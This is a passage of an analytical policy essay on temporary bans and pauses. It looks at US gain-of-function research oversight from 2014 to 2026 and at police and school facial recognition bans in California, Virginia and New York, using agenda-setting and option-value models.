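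NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So many exemptions suggest that the pause initially covered a good deal of work that had not worried its designers. Some of the MERS projects, for instance, aimed to develop laboratory animals for testing treatments, at a time when the disease was spreading in the Middle East.

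Deciding what the pause covered was difficult because "reasonably anticipated" calls for a prediction about an experiment that nobody has done yet. NIH's own staff made that prediction. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes emails about a case from mid-2016, in which an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, discussed whether it needed stricter scrutiny, and let it go ahead.

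U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against this kind of research, presents the emails as proof of weak oversight, but they don't prove it. A committee that raises doubts and then decides a project falls outside a rule may have applied the rule correctly. Still, the vetting does seem to have been informal, and nobody independent of NIH took part in it.

### Referral and review under the 2017 framework

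The framework applied to what HHS called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These were pathogens whose transmissibility or virulence (power to cause disease) had been enhanced, making them likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. A virus that spread very easily but seriously harmed few of those it infected could therefore fall outside the definition.

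The framework covered every pathogen, not just the three groups of viruses covered by the pause. Its scope was otherwise much narrower, because it applied only if the result was likely to be a pandemic threat to humans. The pause had applied to any expected increase in harm or airborne spread among mammals.

Under the process NIH described, outside scientists first judged a proposal's merit, as they do for any grant. If they noticed that it might involve an enhanced pathogen, an NIH official recorded this in an administrative note, but the observation could not affect the proposal's score. NIH program officials then checked all projects under consideration for funding and sent any that met the definition to HHS. A multidisciplinary group there reviewed each project before the funding agency made its decision.

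The group applied eight criteria. Among other things, the research had to be scientifically sound and ethically justifiable, its benefits had to justify its risks, and the laboratory had to be able to do it safely and respond quickly to accidents. There also had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well.

These rules were binding by the definitions used here, because HHS could refuse funding or attach safety conditions to a grant, and a researcher who ignored the conditions risked losing the grant. But HHS could apply the criteria only to projects that NIH had sent it. NIH therefore decided which of the projects it wanted to fund needed HHS review, much as it had once both funded and regulated recombinant DNA research.

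### Four projects in seven years

The framework was in use from December 2017 until spring 2025. In that time the HHS group reviewed four projects, all from NIH's infectious disease institute. The HHS office for emergency preparedness (ASPR) lists the outcomes on its *Research Reviews* page.

| Project | Year referred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Approved with changes |
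| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Approved with changes; support ended in August 2020 |
| A network of influenza research centers | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen part refused; the rest funded until March 2021 |
| Undisclosed | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen part refused; nothing funded |

The two approved projects belonged to Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose work had set off the dispute in 2011. Both projects passed NIH's scientific review in 2013 but were halted by the 2014 pause, and NIH redirected their money to other experiments within the same grants. NIH released funds for the paused work in 2019, more than a year after the pause officially ended.

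These four cases are too few to establish whether the review was strict. But HHS turned down two projects that NIH's scientific reviewers had rated highly, and it required changes to the approved projects that were meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. This suggests the review was probably not just for show.

The number of referrals may be low because very few scientists propose such experiments, or because NIH read the definition narrowly. As a rough comparison, Collins's figures imply that NIH stopped eleven projects under the earlier pause and did not exempt them, and only two of those later went to HHS. The other nine may have ended, dropped the disputed experiments, or fallen outside the new definition. Any that fell outside it could resume without meeting a new requirement.

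In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for deciding what counted as "reasonably anticipated". The finding makes it more plausible that NIH read the phrase narrowly, but it does not prove that NIH missed any particular project.

### A narrow, closed review and a costly pause

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for stricter control of these experiments, told CIDRAP in 2017 that the framework was "a small step forward". But he thought the requirement to show that no safer alternative existed would be too easy to meet. Researchers who ask whether one specific strain could easily become transmissible can always meet it, because only a dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. He also thought the question was not very useful, since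 every strain in nature is different.

The first two reviews went much as Lipsitch had predicted. ASPR reports that the group found no feasible and equally effective alternative "to address the same question" with less risk. The group may be right, but a reviewer who accepts the applicant's question has already accepted most of the case for the research. A better criterion would have been whether the answer was worth having.

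Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected to an exemption for surveillance, which tracks viruses circulating in nature. He argued that a project's purpose does not change the danger of a new strain. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the biosecurity board, worried that the framework left open how researchers should publish dangerous results. The board came to share some of these concerns, and in 2023 it recommended covering pathogens that are only moderately transmissible or virulent and removing the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development.

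The process was also closed to the public. HHS did not publish the names of its reviewers, and most people learned of the two approvals from a reporter at *Science* in February 2019. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that some board members complained about the secrecy after HHS reconvened the board in 2022. The public still cannot see why HHS refused the other two projects, because it keeps unfunded proposals confidential, as is normal for grant applications. But the refusals are the best evidence that the review worked, so the secrecy hurts the framework's defenders as much as its critics.

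Researchers saw the same years differently. Paul Duprex, a virologist then at Boston University, told CIDRAP that he had colleagues whose work was in limbo, that a great deal of time had gone into justifying experiments, and that there was no way to know whether the stalled studies would have advanced the field. Kawaoka's group had continued related work without live virus and planned to propose the experiments it had been unable to do. Researchers and many critics welcomed the framework when it came, the researchers mainly because it finally gave them some clarity.

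Both complaints stem from the same vague wording. During the pause, researchers suffered because officials applied it broadly and then had to exempt almost half of the projects. Critics objected to it afterward, when officials had no clear duty to apply it to anything. A more exact definition would have helped both groups, but it is difficult to write because the danger of an experiment depends on a result that nobody has seen yet.

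### The second federal pause

In May 2024 the White House published a replacement for the 2017 framework, to take effect on May 6, 2025. It dealt with the referral problem by shifting the first step to researchers. Under NIH's plan for applying it, researchers would have to assess their own work with a review body at their institution, both when proposing a project and throughout it. NIH advised universities to start training staff.

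Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, defended the American rules before a Senate committee that July. Wolinetz (2024) testified that they were imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and that officials had not assembled any of them "in haste". The claim about haste is hard to dispute, since the 2017 framework took three years and its successor arrived more than six years after that.

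The replacement did not take effect as planned. On May 5, 2025, one day before it was due, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. The White House science office had 120 days, until September 2, to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

For more than a year, the order left universities and their biosafety officers unsure which rules applied, including whether the 2024 policy was in force. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether research that the 2024 policy would have covered was still subject to the older policies. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the 2024 policy as introduced and then quickly rescinded, but when the government issued a new policy, it listed the 2024 one among those it was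 replacing.

NIH acted on the suspension within days, and in June 2025 it gave grantees a definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that enhances its ability to cause disease or increases its transmissibility. This could apply to almost any germ, whereas the 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses.

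Under the new definition, NIH paused about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. NIH also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. In September, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. If both reports are right, NIH was pausing relatively safe work while still funding some of the work the pause was meant to stop.

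Reason also noted that the deadline had passed with no policy. The government completed it on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

### What the 2026 policy changed

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The pause has become a permanent ban for the research the policy covers.

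The ban applies to any biological agent. A project falls under it if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if this could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, changing which hosts it can infect, and re-creating an extinct agent.

Research that only might lead to such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can still receive money, but an independent body must first review it to make sure it does not meet the definition of banned research, and then make a recommendation to the funding agency. The body must report publicly on its recommendations every year, which the HHS group did not have to do.

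The policy also addresses the earlier dependence on NIH's judgment. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Anyone who fails to recognize and report unexpected dangerous results may lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties are much heavier than those in the 2017 framework. The policy still largely excludes privately funded work, although the government plans to look for ways to cover it.

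Scientists are divided about the policy, and some who wanted tighter rules are unhappy with it. In the article that Huxiu carried, Lipsitch said it could turn out either too permissive or too strict. The text partly supports this view. It prohibits a category of research, but under a footnote, officials should weigh the potential benefits for medicines and vaccines against the possible harm. Depending on how seriously officials take the footnote, they could allow a good deal of that research or stop many ordinary studies of how germs cause disease.

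Others object to the ban itself. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

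The suspension continued after the policy was completed. The 2025 order had stopped the research "at least until" there was a policy, and the policy keeps it stopped until agencies issue guidance on applying the rules and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that flagged projects would stay paused until then.

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, to create the body. It sets conflicting deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH adopted the shorter period, which ended on November 17. The longer one runs until January 16, 2027.

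By early December neither condition appeared to have been met. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that its research office keeps for staff, still had the policy on its watchlist on November 24 and advised institutions to keep monitoring for guidance. The list included an NIH notice of November 16 and NIH's guidance on a different policy, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so it probably would have included guidance on this policy if NIH had issued any. ASPR had announced that a federally funded research center would administer the review body and that more details would follow, but had posted no reviews.

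### Whether a condition can be met on paper

The government had promised to keep the pause until it had a policy, and in 2017 it lifted the pause on the day it issued one. This formally met the condition, but the new review group had not yet reviewed any projects under the framework. Inglesby told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see whether the framework was working as intended before the pause ended, and he suggested that agencies publish their experience with it.

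HHS could have tested the review process before lifting the pause, because the pause applied to funding and the review took place before any money was released. It could have put the two bird flu projects through the process first, published an account of how it weighed the risks, and then lifted the pause. This would have delayed the two projects little, since they did not receive funds for the paused work until 2019 anyway. It would have held up projects that did not meet the new definition and were free to resume as soon as the pause ended, but NIH could have released those separately once it determined that they were outside the scope.

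The condition set in 2026 is harder to satisfy with a document alone, because it also requires a review body to be "established." That is still a low standard. A body with a charter and a list of members would arguably meet it before considering any proposals, and the suspension would then end with the review process untested, as it was in 2017.

If the condition is more demanding, officials may never meet it. The projects paused in 2025 could stay stopped, like the fetal research whose ethics board lost its budget. Officials missed the deadline for the policy by ten months and seem to have missed the next two as well, and only the researchers have suffered for it.

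A government could guard against both problems by requiring the review body to complete and publish a few real reviews before a pause ends, and by setting a deadline after which somebody outside the agency has to decide whether to continue the pause. None of the three pauses had such a provision.

Legislation could make the reviewers more secure. U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senator Rand Paul reported to the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute. A president could not replace the board by executive order, which is how the 2024 policy was replaced the day before it was due to start. But Congress would still have to fund the board, and the bioethics committee of 1985 ended despite having a statute.

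## Ending on a date: police facial recognition in California and Virginia

If a pause has a fixed end date, officials cannot prolong it by doing nothing, because it ends whether or not anyone has finished a policy or set up a review body. But the law after that date depends on the default at expiry (the legal position if nobody acts), which lawmakers often set in a single sentence when they write the pause.

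The default matters because it determines which side has to pass a new law. People who want limits must pass one if the activity becomes legal again, and the activity's supporters must pass one if it stays forbidden. In most American states, this takes a majority in two chambers and the governor's signature, and opponents can stop the bill at any of these stages.

California and Virginia both restricted police use of facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with a database of known faces and returns possible matches. California's restriction had an end date, after which police use was legal again and no state rules governed it. Virginia's restriction had no end date and applied until the legislature authorized the technology by statute, which it did with fairly detailed rules that had their own end date.

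### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) models how much power the default gives whoever controls the agenda. In the model, an official who wants a large budget makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they refuse, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. The worse that level is for voters, the larger the budget they will accept to avoid it.

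The same reasoning applies to facial recognition. Suppose every possible law lies on a line from 0 (police may not use the technology) to 1 (they may use it without restriction). Each legislator has a favorite point and prefers laws closer to it. The median legislator, who has half of the others on each side, is at 0.4 and so wants fairly tight rules. A gatekeeper, such as a committee chair, decides whether there will be a bill and what is in it, and nobody can amend it. If the default is *q*, a bill at *x* passes when the median legislator likes it at least as much as *q*, which means |*x* − 0.4| ≤ |*q* − 0.4|.

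If the gatekeeper is at 1, wanting unrestricted use, and the default is also 1, the gatekeeper already has the ideal outcome and offers no bill. The median legislator is 0.6 away from the default and would accept any other law on the line in its place. The technology is therefore unrestricted, even though most of the chamber would have voted for some rules.

With a default of 0, police cannot use the technology at all without a bill, so the same gatekeeper now needs one. The median legislator is now only 0.4 away from the default and will accept anything up to 0.8, which is equally far away on the other side. The gatekeeper therefore proposes rules at 0.8, and they pass, although they are much looser than most of the chamber wanted. (At exactly 0.8 the median legislator is indifferent, but a slightly lower proposal would break the tie.)

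If the gatekeeper instead prefers 0 and the default is also 0, the gatekeeper offers no bill and the ban lasts, although the median legislator would prefer to allow some use.

| Gatekeeper's favorite point | Default | Laws the median would accept | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | None | 1, unrestricted use |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | Rules at 0.8 | 0.8, loose rules |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | None | 0, a lasting ban |
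| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | A ban | 0, a ban by new law |

The last row shows that a default of legality can hurt the technology's supporters. If their opponents control the agenda, the median legislator may dislike unrestricted use enough to accept a complete ban. A gatekeeper who agrees with the median legislator would propose 0.4 under either default. The default therefore matters most when the people who control the agenda want something quite different from what the chamber wants.

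Real legislatures are messier. They have several gatekeepers, members can often amend bills, and nobody knows exactly where the median is.

### California: two votes short

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) barred police from using facial recognition and similar identification software with body cameras or their footage. The ban also covered other cameras officers carried and searches that someone else ran for them. Anyone could sue for a court order against a department that broke the law. Police could still use the software on other images, such as security-camera footage. The ban took effect on January 1, 2020, and its final clause repealed it automatically on January 1, 2023.

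The ban ended a large program in the San Diego area. According to Voice of San Diego, a local news site, police and other agencies there had used 1,300 phones and tablets to scan faces more than 65,000 times between 2016 and 2018. It is hard to tell how useful this was, because none of the police agencies that the site surveyed had tracked whether the scans led to arrests or prosecutions. A later bill stated that the program had produced none in seven years, but this probably means only that none were recorded.

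In 2022 Senator Steven Bradford proposed SB 1038, which would have made the ban permanent. At the last minute he agreed to a three-year extension instead, but the bill still fell two votes short in the Senate. A lobbyist for the state's sheriffs argued that it was shortsighted to ban a tool that could protect the public while shootings and brazen thefts were rising. The staff of the Senate's public safety committee had found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered the police.

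Two San Diego senators who had supported the original ban, Brian Jones and Ben Hueso, did not vote. A California bill needs the votes of a majority of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If both had voted yes, the extension would have passed the Senate. (Both had some personal reason for caution, because a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had wrongly matched them, and Bradford, to people who had been arrested.)

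Hueso's office gave no explanation. Jones abstained "because the studies are still pending", according to his communications director. A legislator who thinks the evidence is incomplete may reasonably want to leave things as they are, but under the 2019 act the ban would expire if the legislature did nothing. If the act had kept the ban in force until the legislature voted to end it, the same abstention would have helped to preserve the ban.

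The expiry in January 2023 mainly restored police's legal permission to use the technology. None of the local agencies surveyed by Voice of San Diego had immediate plans to bring it back, though none ruled it out. Axon, the best-known maker of body cameras, had also declined to offer it. In the city of San Diego, a new ordinance required officials to write a use policy and an impact report, consult residents and a privacy board, and get the city council's approval. Officers on federal task forces were exempt from disclosing what they used.

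Legislators tried again that spring. Phil Ting, who had sponsored the 2019 ban, complained in Government Technology's *California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech* that "we actually have no safeguards". This was slightly overstated, since San Francisco, Oakland and several other cities had their own bans, but the state had not replaced the expired law. Ting did not think the legislature would pass another ban, so he proposed rules instead.

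His bill, which CalMatters' *AB 642* (2023) reproduces, would have let police use the technology to identify suspected felons, people under arrest, missing or dead people, and anyone they needed to identify to prevent an immediate death or serious injury. Departments would have had to publish their policies and report each use to the state auditor, and people harmed by a violation could have sued for damages. The bill never got out of committee in the Assembly and formally failed on February 1, 2024.

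A competing bill by Lori Wilson, *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (California Legislature, 2023), would have restored the body-camera ban. The ban was originally set to last ten years, but a committee cut this to three so that the legislature could reconsider it as the technology improved. The bill passed the Assembly, which suggests that Ting had been somewhat too pessimistic, but it stalled in the Senate after Senator Steve Glazer had it moved to the inactive file in September 2023.

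Something between a ban and no rules seems to have had a good deal of support. At the hearing on Wilson's bill, Juan Alanis, a former police sergeant, called a ban "a terrible idea" but said he would support restrictions. Other members sympathized with the bill's concerns but thought a full prohibition unnecessary. Some people, though, seem to have opposed Ting's rules as too weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023) says the arguments against his bill included the story of Robert Williams, a Black man whom police jailed for a burglary after a false match. Anyone who opposed the rules in the hope of a ban did not get one, and the rules were not adopted either.

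In February 2024, thirteen months after the expiry, the outcome in California was quiet resumption.

### Virginia: no use without a statute

Virginia's ban was broader and had no end date. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 537* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute authorized it by name. Departments already using it had to stop on July 1, 2021. The ban did not apply to the Virginia State Police or to commercial airports.

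The ban's termination condition was a decision by the legislature, and by default the technology stayed forbidden. Still, many lawmakers seem to have thought of the ban as temporary. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reported the following year that legislators of both parties viewed it that way.

The ban was popular at first. The Progress-Index (2021), a Virginia newspaper, reported that the House approved the final version 99 to 1 and the Senate unanimously, and that police lobbyists had put up little resistance. The original version would have let a local government lift the ban for its own police. Ryan McDougle, a Republican senator, had this changed so that only the state legislature could lift it. The head of the sheriffs' association then objected. In a statement to a local television station, which Security Magazine quoted, he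 said that the local option, with public input, had been acceptable because facial recognition was a valuable tool for some purposes.

McDougle's change probably helped the police in the end. Under the local option, supporters of the technology would have had to persuade one city or county after another. Instead, they needed to win only once, and did so within a year.

The new law, SB 741, passed the House in 2022 with the votes of 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats, and the Senate with those of 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who had taken office that January, signed it, and it took effect on July 1, a year after the ban did.

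### What the rules required

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) allowed police to use the technology under these main conditions:

- Police could use it for fourteen purposes, including identifying crime suspects, victims, witnesses, missing people and people unable to identify themselves.
- The software had to score at least 98 percent true positives in a federal test and perform about equally well across races, skin tones, ethnicities and genders.
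- A department had to notify its local government 30 days before acquiring the software, and to publish a policy at least as strict as a model written by the State Police before using it.
- Police could not cite a match in an application for a search or arrest warrant, track an identified person through public places in real time, or build a database from live video.
- Departments had to keep records of every search and publish a report each year.

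An officer who ran a search for an unauthorized purpose or broke the department's policy committed a misdemeanor and could be fined up to $500. After a second violation, the department had to fire the officer, who could also be jailed for up to a year. These rules were binding, and on paper they were much tougher than the funding conditions that governed recombinant DNA research.

The duty to publish an annual report was weaker. It fell on police chiefs, and the act attached no penalty to missing it.

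Virginia's long list of purposes let police search for a suspect in any crime and for anyone who might be a witness. Ting's bill would have limited searches for suspects to felonies. But Virginia was stricter about warrants, because Ting's bill would only have prevented a match from being the sole basis for one.

The accuracy requirement was less demanding than it sounds. The true positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, but not how often it offers the wrong person, which is the error that gets innocent people arrested. The software also needed to reach 98 percent on only one relevant set of images. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary for police and prosecutors, describes the threshold as 98 percent across all demographic groups, but the act set no number for individual groups.

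### The arguments over Virginia's rules

Supporters of SB 741 argued that the ban was depriving police of useful leads. They thought facial recognition could have helped investigators with several murders committed in Northern Virginia after the ban, including those by a suspected serial killer. Christian Quinn, a retired police major who had led an analysis unit in the region, told legislators that police had used the technology in thousands of cases without a misidentification. He also described a case in which it had helped clear a man already in jail, and pointed out that human witnesses often identify the wrong person.

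These claims come from an account by the Security Industry Association, whose members sell such systems. The claim of no misidentifications in thousands of cases is hard to believe without an independent check, because mistakes could go undiscovered. The argument about witnesses is stronger, because police have to identify suspects somehow, and the software's errors should be compared with those police would make without it.

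The ACLU of Virginia objected that the rules let police search millions of images, including social media photos, without a warrant and with little oversight. It also argued that the software was unreliable on Black and brown faces, and that the state should wait for unbiased research before giving it to more agencies.

The objection about warrants had some basis in Virginia law. In 2021 the legislature had required that any future statute authorizing the technology keep it under the local department's exclusive control and allow access to the data only with a warrant. The 2022 legislature deleted these requirements, which shows that a default can force the next legislature to vote before anything changes but cannot control what it enacts.

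There was also evidence that treating a match only as a lead does not always protect people. The California committee cited five known cases of police wrongly arresting Black men after facial recognition errors. The printout in Williams's case was labeled in capital letters as neither a positive identification nor grounds for arrest.

Virginia's rule went further by keeping matches out of warrant applications altogether. But an officer could still have shown the matched photograph to a witness and then cited only the witness. The judge would not have known that software had picked the suspect. A defendant might have found out later, since the act required departments to keep records good enough for use in criminal trials. A better rule would probably have let police mention the match but required them to present independent evidence as well.

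### Three departments that used it

The act required a state agency to analyze how police were using the technology and report by November 2025. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) could not include this analysis because no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024.

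The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus departments to find out why, and 154 gave usable answers. Of these, 151 had not used the technology. The most common reasons were a lack of money, never having considered it, a lack of staff, and doubts that it would help with the kinds of crime they investigated. Fewer cited the difficulty of complying with the state's policy and reporting requirements.

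Three police departments had used facial recognition without reporting it. Two said that reporting would have endangered ongoing investigations, a reason the law allowed for withholding information. The third did not know it had to report.

The survey is weak evidence about compliance because the departments reported on themselves, 45 of the 199 gave no usable answer, and nobody appears to have checked whether the three users had followed the other rules. But it is informative about demand. Supporters of facial recognition had presented the ban as an urgent danger to public safety, yet very few departments used the technology once it was legal. Those few may have been important, since a few large departments can account for most of a state's difficult investigations.

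### How much the default explains

The two states differ roughly as the agenda-setter model predicts. After California's ban expired, police could use facial recognition as they liked and had no reason to accept rules. Virginia's police needed a bill to use the technology at all, and the one that passed set conditions on its use.

California's record fits the model only in part. Ting's bill died in committee and Wilson's stalled without a Senate vote, which looks like gatekeeping, but SB 1038 reached a vote and lost. In the model, a median legislator at 0.4 would have preferred a ban to unrestricted use. Either the California Senate was more favorable to police use than that, or the outcome depended on senators who were, because the bill needed a majority of all members. Virginia's legislators did not face a take-it-or-leave-it offer either, since they amended SB 741 to add the limit on tracking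 and extend the rules to the State Police.

A change in party control is the most obvious rival explanation. Democrats controlled Virginia's legislature and governorship when the ban passed, and by 2022 Republicans had won the House and the governorship. This probably helped SB 741, because it put supporters of the police in charge of the House's agenda. But the bill could not have passed either chamber without Democratic votes, and Democrats still controlled the Senate, where they supplied most of its support. California had large Democratic majorities throughout and still let its ban expire. The model requires both conditions anyway, so the ban would have lasted if opponents of the technology had controlled Virginia's agenda.

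The difference in scope is a more serious problem for the comparison. California barred police only from using facial recognition with cameras they wore or carried, so they could still search with other images. They had less to gain from a compromise than Virginia's local police, who had lost the technology entirely.

SB 741 also loosened the law for local police, who had been barred from using facial recognition, while adding restrictions for the State Police, who could already use it without any specific rules. Scott Surovell, the bill's Senate sponsor, stressed this, describing the existing situation as "wide open, except for the Constitution". Legislators worried about surveillance could therefore vote for the bill as a way to control the State Police, which may have won it votes that a bill dealing only with local police would not have received.

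Vermont's 2020 ban on police use of facial recognition offers some further support. It had no end date, and legislators soon discovered that it covered software for analyzing evidence in child sexual abuse cases. In 2021 they exempted that software and left the rest of the ban in place. Because the ban was the default, the people who wanted an exception had to explain what they needed it for.

Together, the cases make it fairly likely that the default contributed to the difference, but they don't show how much. Virginia's ban was also open-ended, so it doesn't show what happens when a pause reaches a set date and the activity stays forbidden, though Virginia later provided an example of that.

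### July 1, 2026

The last clause of SB 741 ended the whole act on July 1, 2026. The 2022 legislature had in effect permitted the technology for four years and required a report eight months before the end so that lawmakers could decide whether to continue. But since no department had reported any use, the agency made no recommendations.

The legislature did not renew the act. The Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council listed it as expiring and included no replacement in its long list of new laws for police and prosecutors. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as it stood on July 17, 2026, has the 2021 ban returning for campus police on July 1, and its *Police and Public Order* lists the same change for local police. Both again need a new statute before they can use the technology. Someone who assessed the 2021 ban in 2025 would have recorded binding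 rules, but a year later the ban was back in force.

The same expiry had the opposite effect on the State Police, because the 2021 ban had never applied to them and they had no earlier restriction to return to. Their rules were in *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, a section that SB 741 had added to the Code of Virginia. As of March 2026, that section was due to end on July 1, with no later version listed. After that date, the accuracy threshold, the limits on tracking and the criminal penalties no longer bound the State Police, although they could keep following their own policy.

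This is the cleanest comparison available, because the technology, the legislature and the date were all the same. When the legislature did not act, local police were left with a ban and the State Police with no specific statute. The comparison shows how much a default can matter when nobody acts, but not whether a default of prohibition pushes people to negotiate. Supporters of local use got a bill through in 2022 but not in 2026. Low demand may be the reason, since only 26 departments had told the state they might consider the technology within two years. Democrats had also regained the House and the governorship by then, so the people setting the agenda may have been content with a ban.

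The split may also let local police get around their ban by sending photographs to the State Police. Virginia's 2021 ban does not mention searches that police ask somebody else to run, which California's 2019 act expressly covered. The State Police had been handling requests for help from local departments under the rules that have just expired. A court might still decide that asking the State Police for a search counts as using the technology.

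## The study done during the pause

Many pauses, like Virginia's temporary rules on police facial recognition, come with a study meant to inform the next decision. People accept the pause because they expect to know more by the end of it, and much of the benefit is lost if nobody finishes the study or nobody acts on it.

### When waiting is worth its cost

The usual argument for waiting comes from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Because development is permanent and untouched land can still be developed later, waiting has value if the owner may learn more in the meantime, even if the owner does not mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of what one learns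 by putting off an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, the step is hard to reverse and there is a chance to learn.

Suppose a technology will bring a gain of 100 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 400 if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 25 percent, and a pause long enough to study it causes a loss of 5.

| Choice | Result if safe (75%) | Result if harmful (25%) | Expected value |
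|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −400 | −25 |
| Never go ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, finish a conclusive study, then decide | 95 | −5 | 70 |
| Pause, never finish the study, then forbid | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Pause, never finish the study, then go ahead | 95 | −405 | −30 |

A government that had to decide today would forbid the technology, because allowing it has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25. After a conclusive study, it could allow the technology if it is safe and forbid it otherwise, which has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 − 5 = 70, where 5 is the loss from the delay. The quasi-option value is 75, because the information raises the expected value of the best choice from 0 to 75 before the loss from the delay is subtracted. If nobody finishes the study, the pause loses 5 and the government faces the same choice as before.

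Whether a pause is better than a permanent ban depends on how likely researchers are to finish the study and what happens at expiry if they don't. If the technology stays forbidden without a result, the pause is better as long as they have more than a one in fifteen chance of finishing. If the technology becomes legal on a fixed date regardless, the chance has to be above 30 percent, because an unfinished study leads to the gamble the government wanted to avoid.

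The study does not have to be perfect. The pause would still be worth 50 if the study missed one harmful technology in five but never raised a false alarm. Waiting has no advantage, however, if the harm is easy to stop. If officials could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble and lose only 20, going ahead immediately would also be worth 70.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But people can learn about some technologies only by using them, so stopping all use also stops the learning. A pause on such a technology needs an exception for trials, or evidence from places that have not paused.

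### Facial recognition in New York schools

Lockport High School in western New York was installing facial recognition cameras by July 2018, as a photograph in Newsday's *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023) shows. In December 2020 a state law stopped public and private schools from buying or using biometric identification, which recognizes people by physical traits such as faces and fingerprints. The main exceptions were checking job applicants' fingerprints and identifying employees who had consented in writing.

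The ban was to last until July 1, 2022, or until the state's education commissioner authorized the technology, whichever came later. Before the commissioner could authorize it, the state's technology office had to issue a report written in consultation with the education department. The report had to cover twelve topics and recommend when schools should be able to use the technology.

The office issued its report on August 7, 2023, more than a year after the ban could first have ended. The ban stayed in force meanwhile, so the delay made schools that wanted the technology wait but did not settle whether they could use it. Seven weeks later, Commissioner Betty Rosa ordered schools not to buy or use facial recognition unless a later order replaces hers (New York State Education Department, 2023). Schools that had bought such systems with money from a state education fund before the law passed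 had to stop using them and certify that they had. Rosa let individual schools decide whether to use other biometric technology, but they must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

The order ended the pause by permanently banning facial recognition in schools and permitting other biometric technologies. News accounts emphasized different parts of that decision. The Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023), published by a trade group for security companies, led with the permission, while StateScoop's *New York bans facial recognition tech in schools* led with the ban.

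There is fairly good evidence that the report influenced the decision. In the order, Rosa cited the report's concerns about higher rates of false matches for several groups, including children and people of color. Rosa wrote that these concerns outweighed the claimed benefits because there was little information about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. Rosa also followed the report in treating facial recognition differently from fingerprinting. According to StateScoop, the people officials consulted were "overwhelmingly against" biometric technology in schools, so keeping the whole ban would have been simpler if Rosa had only wanted to satisfy opponents.

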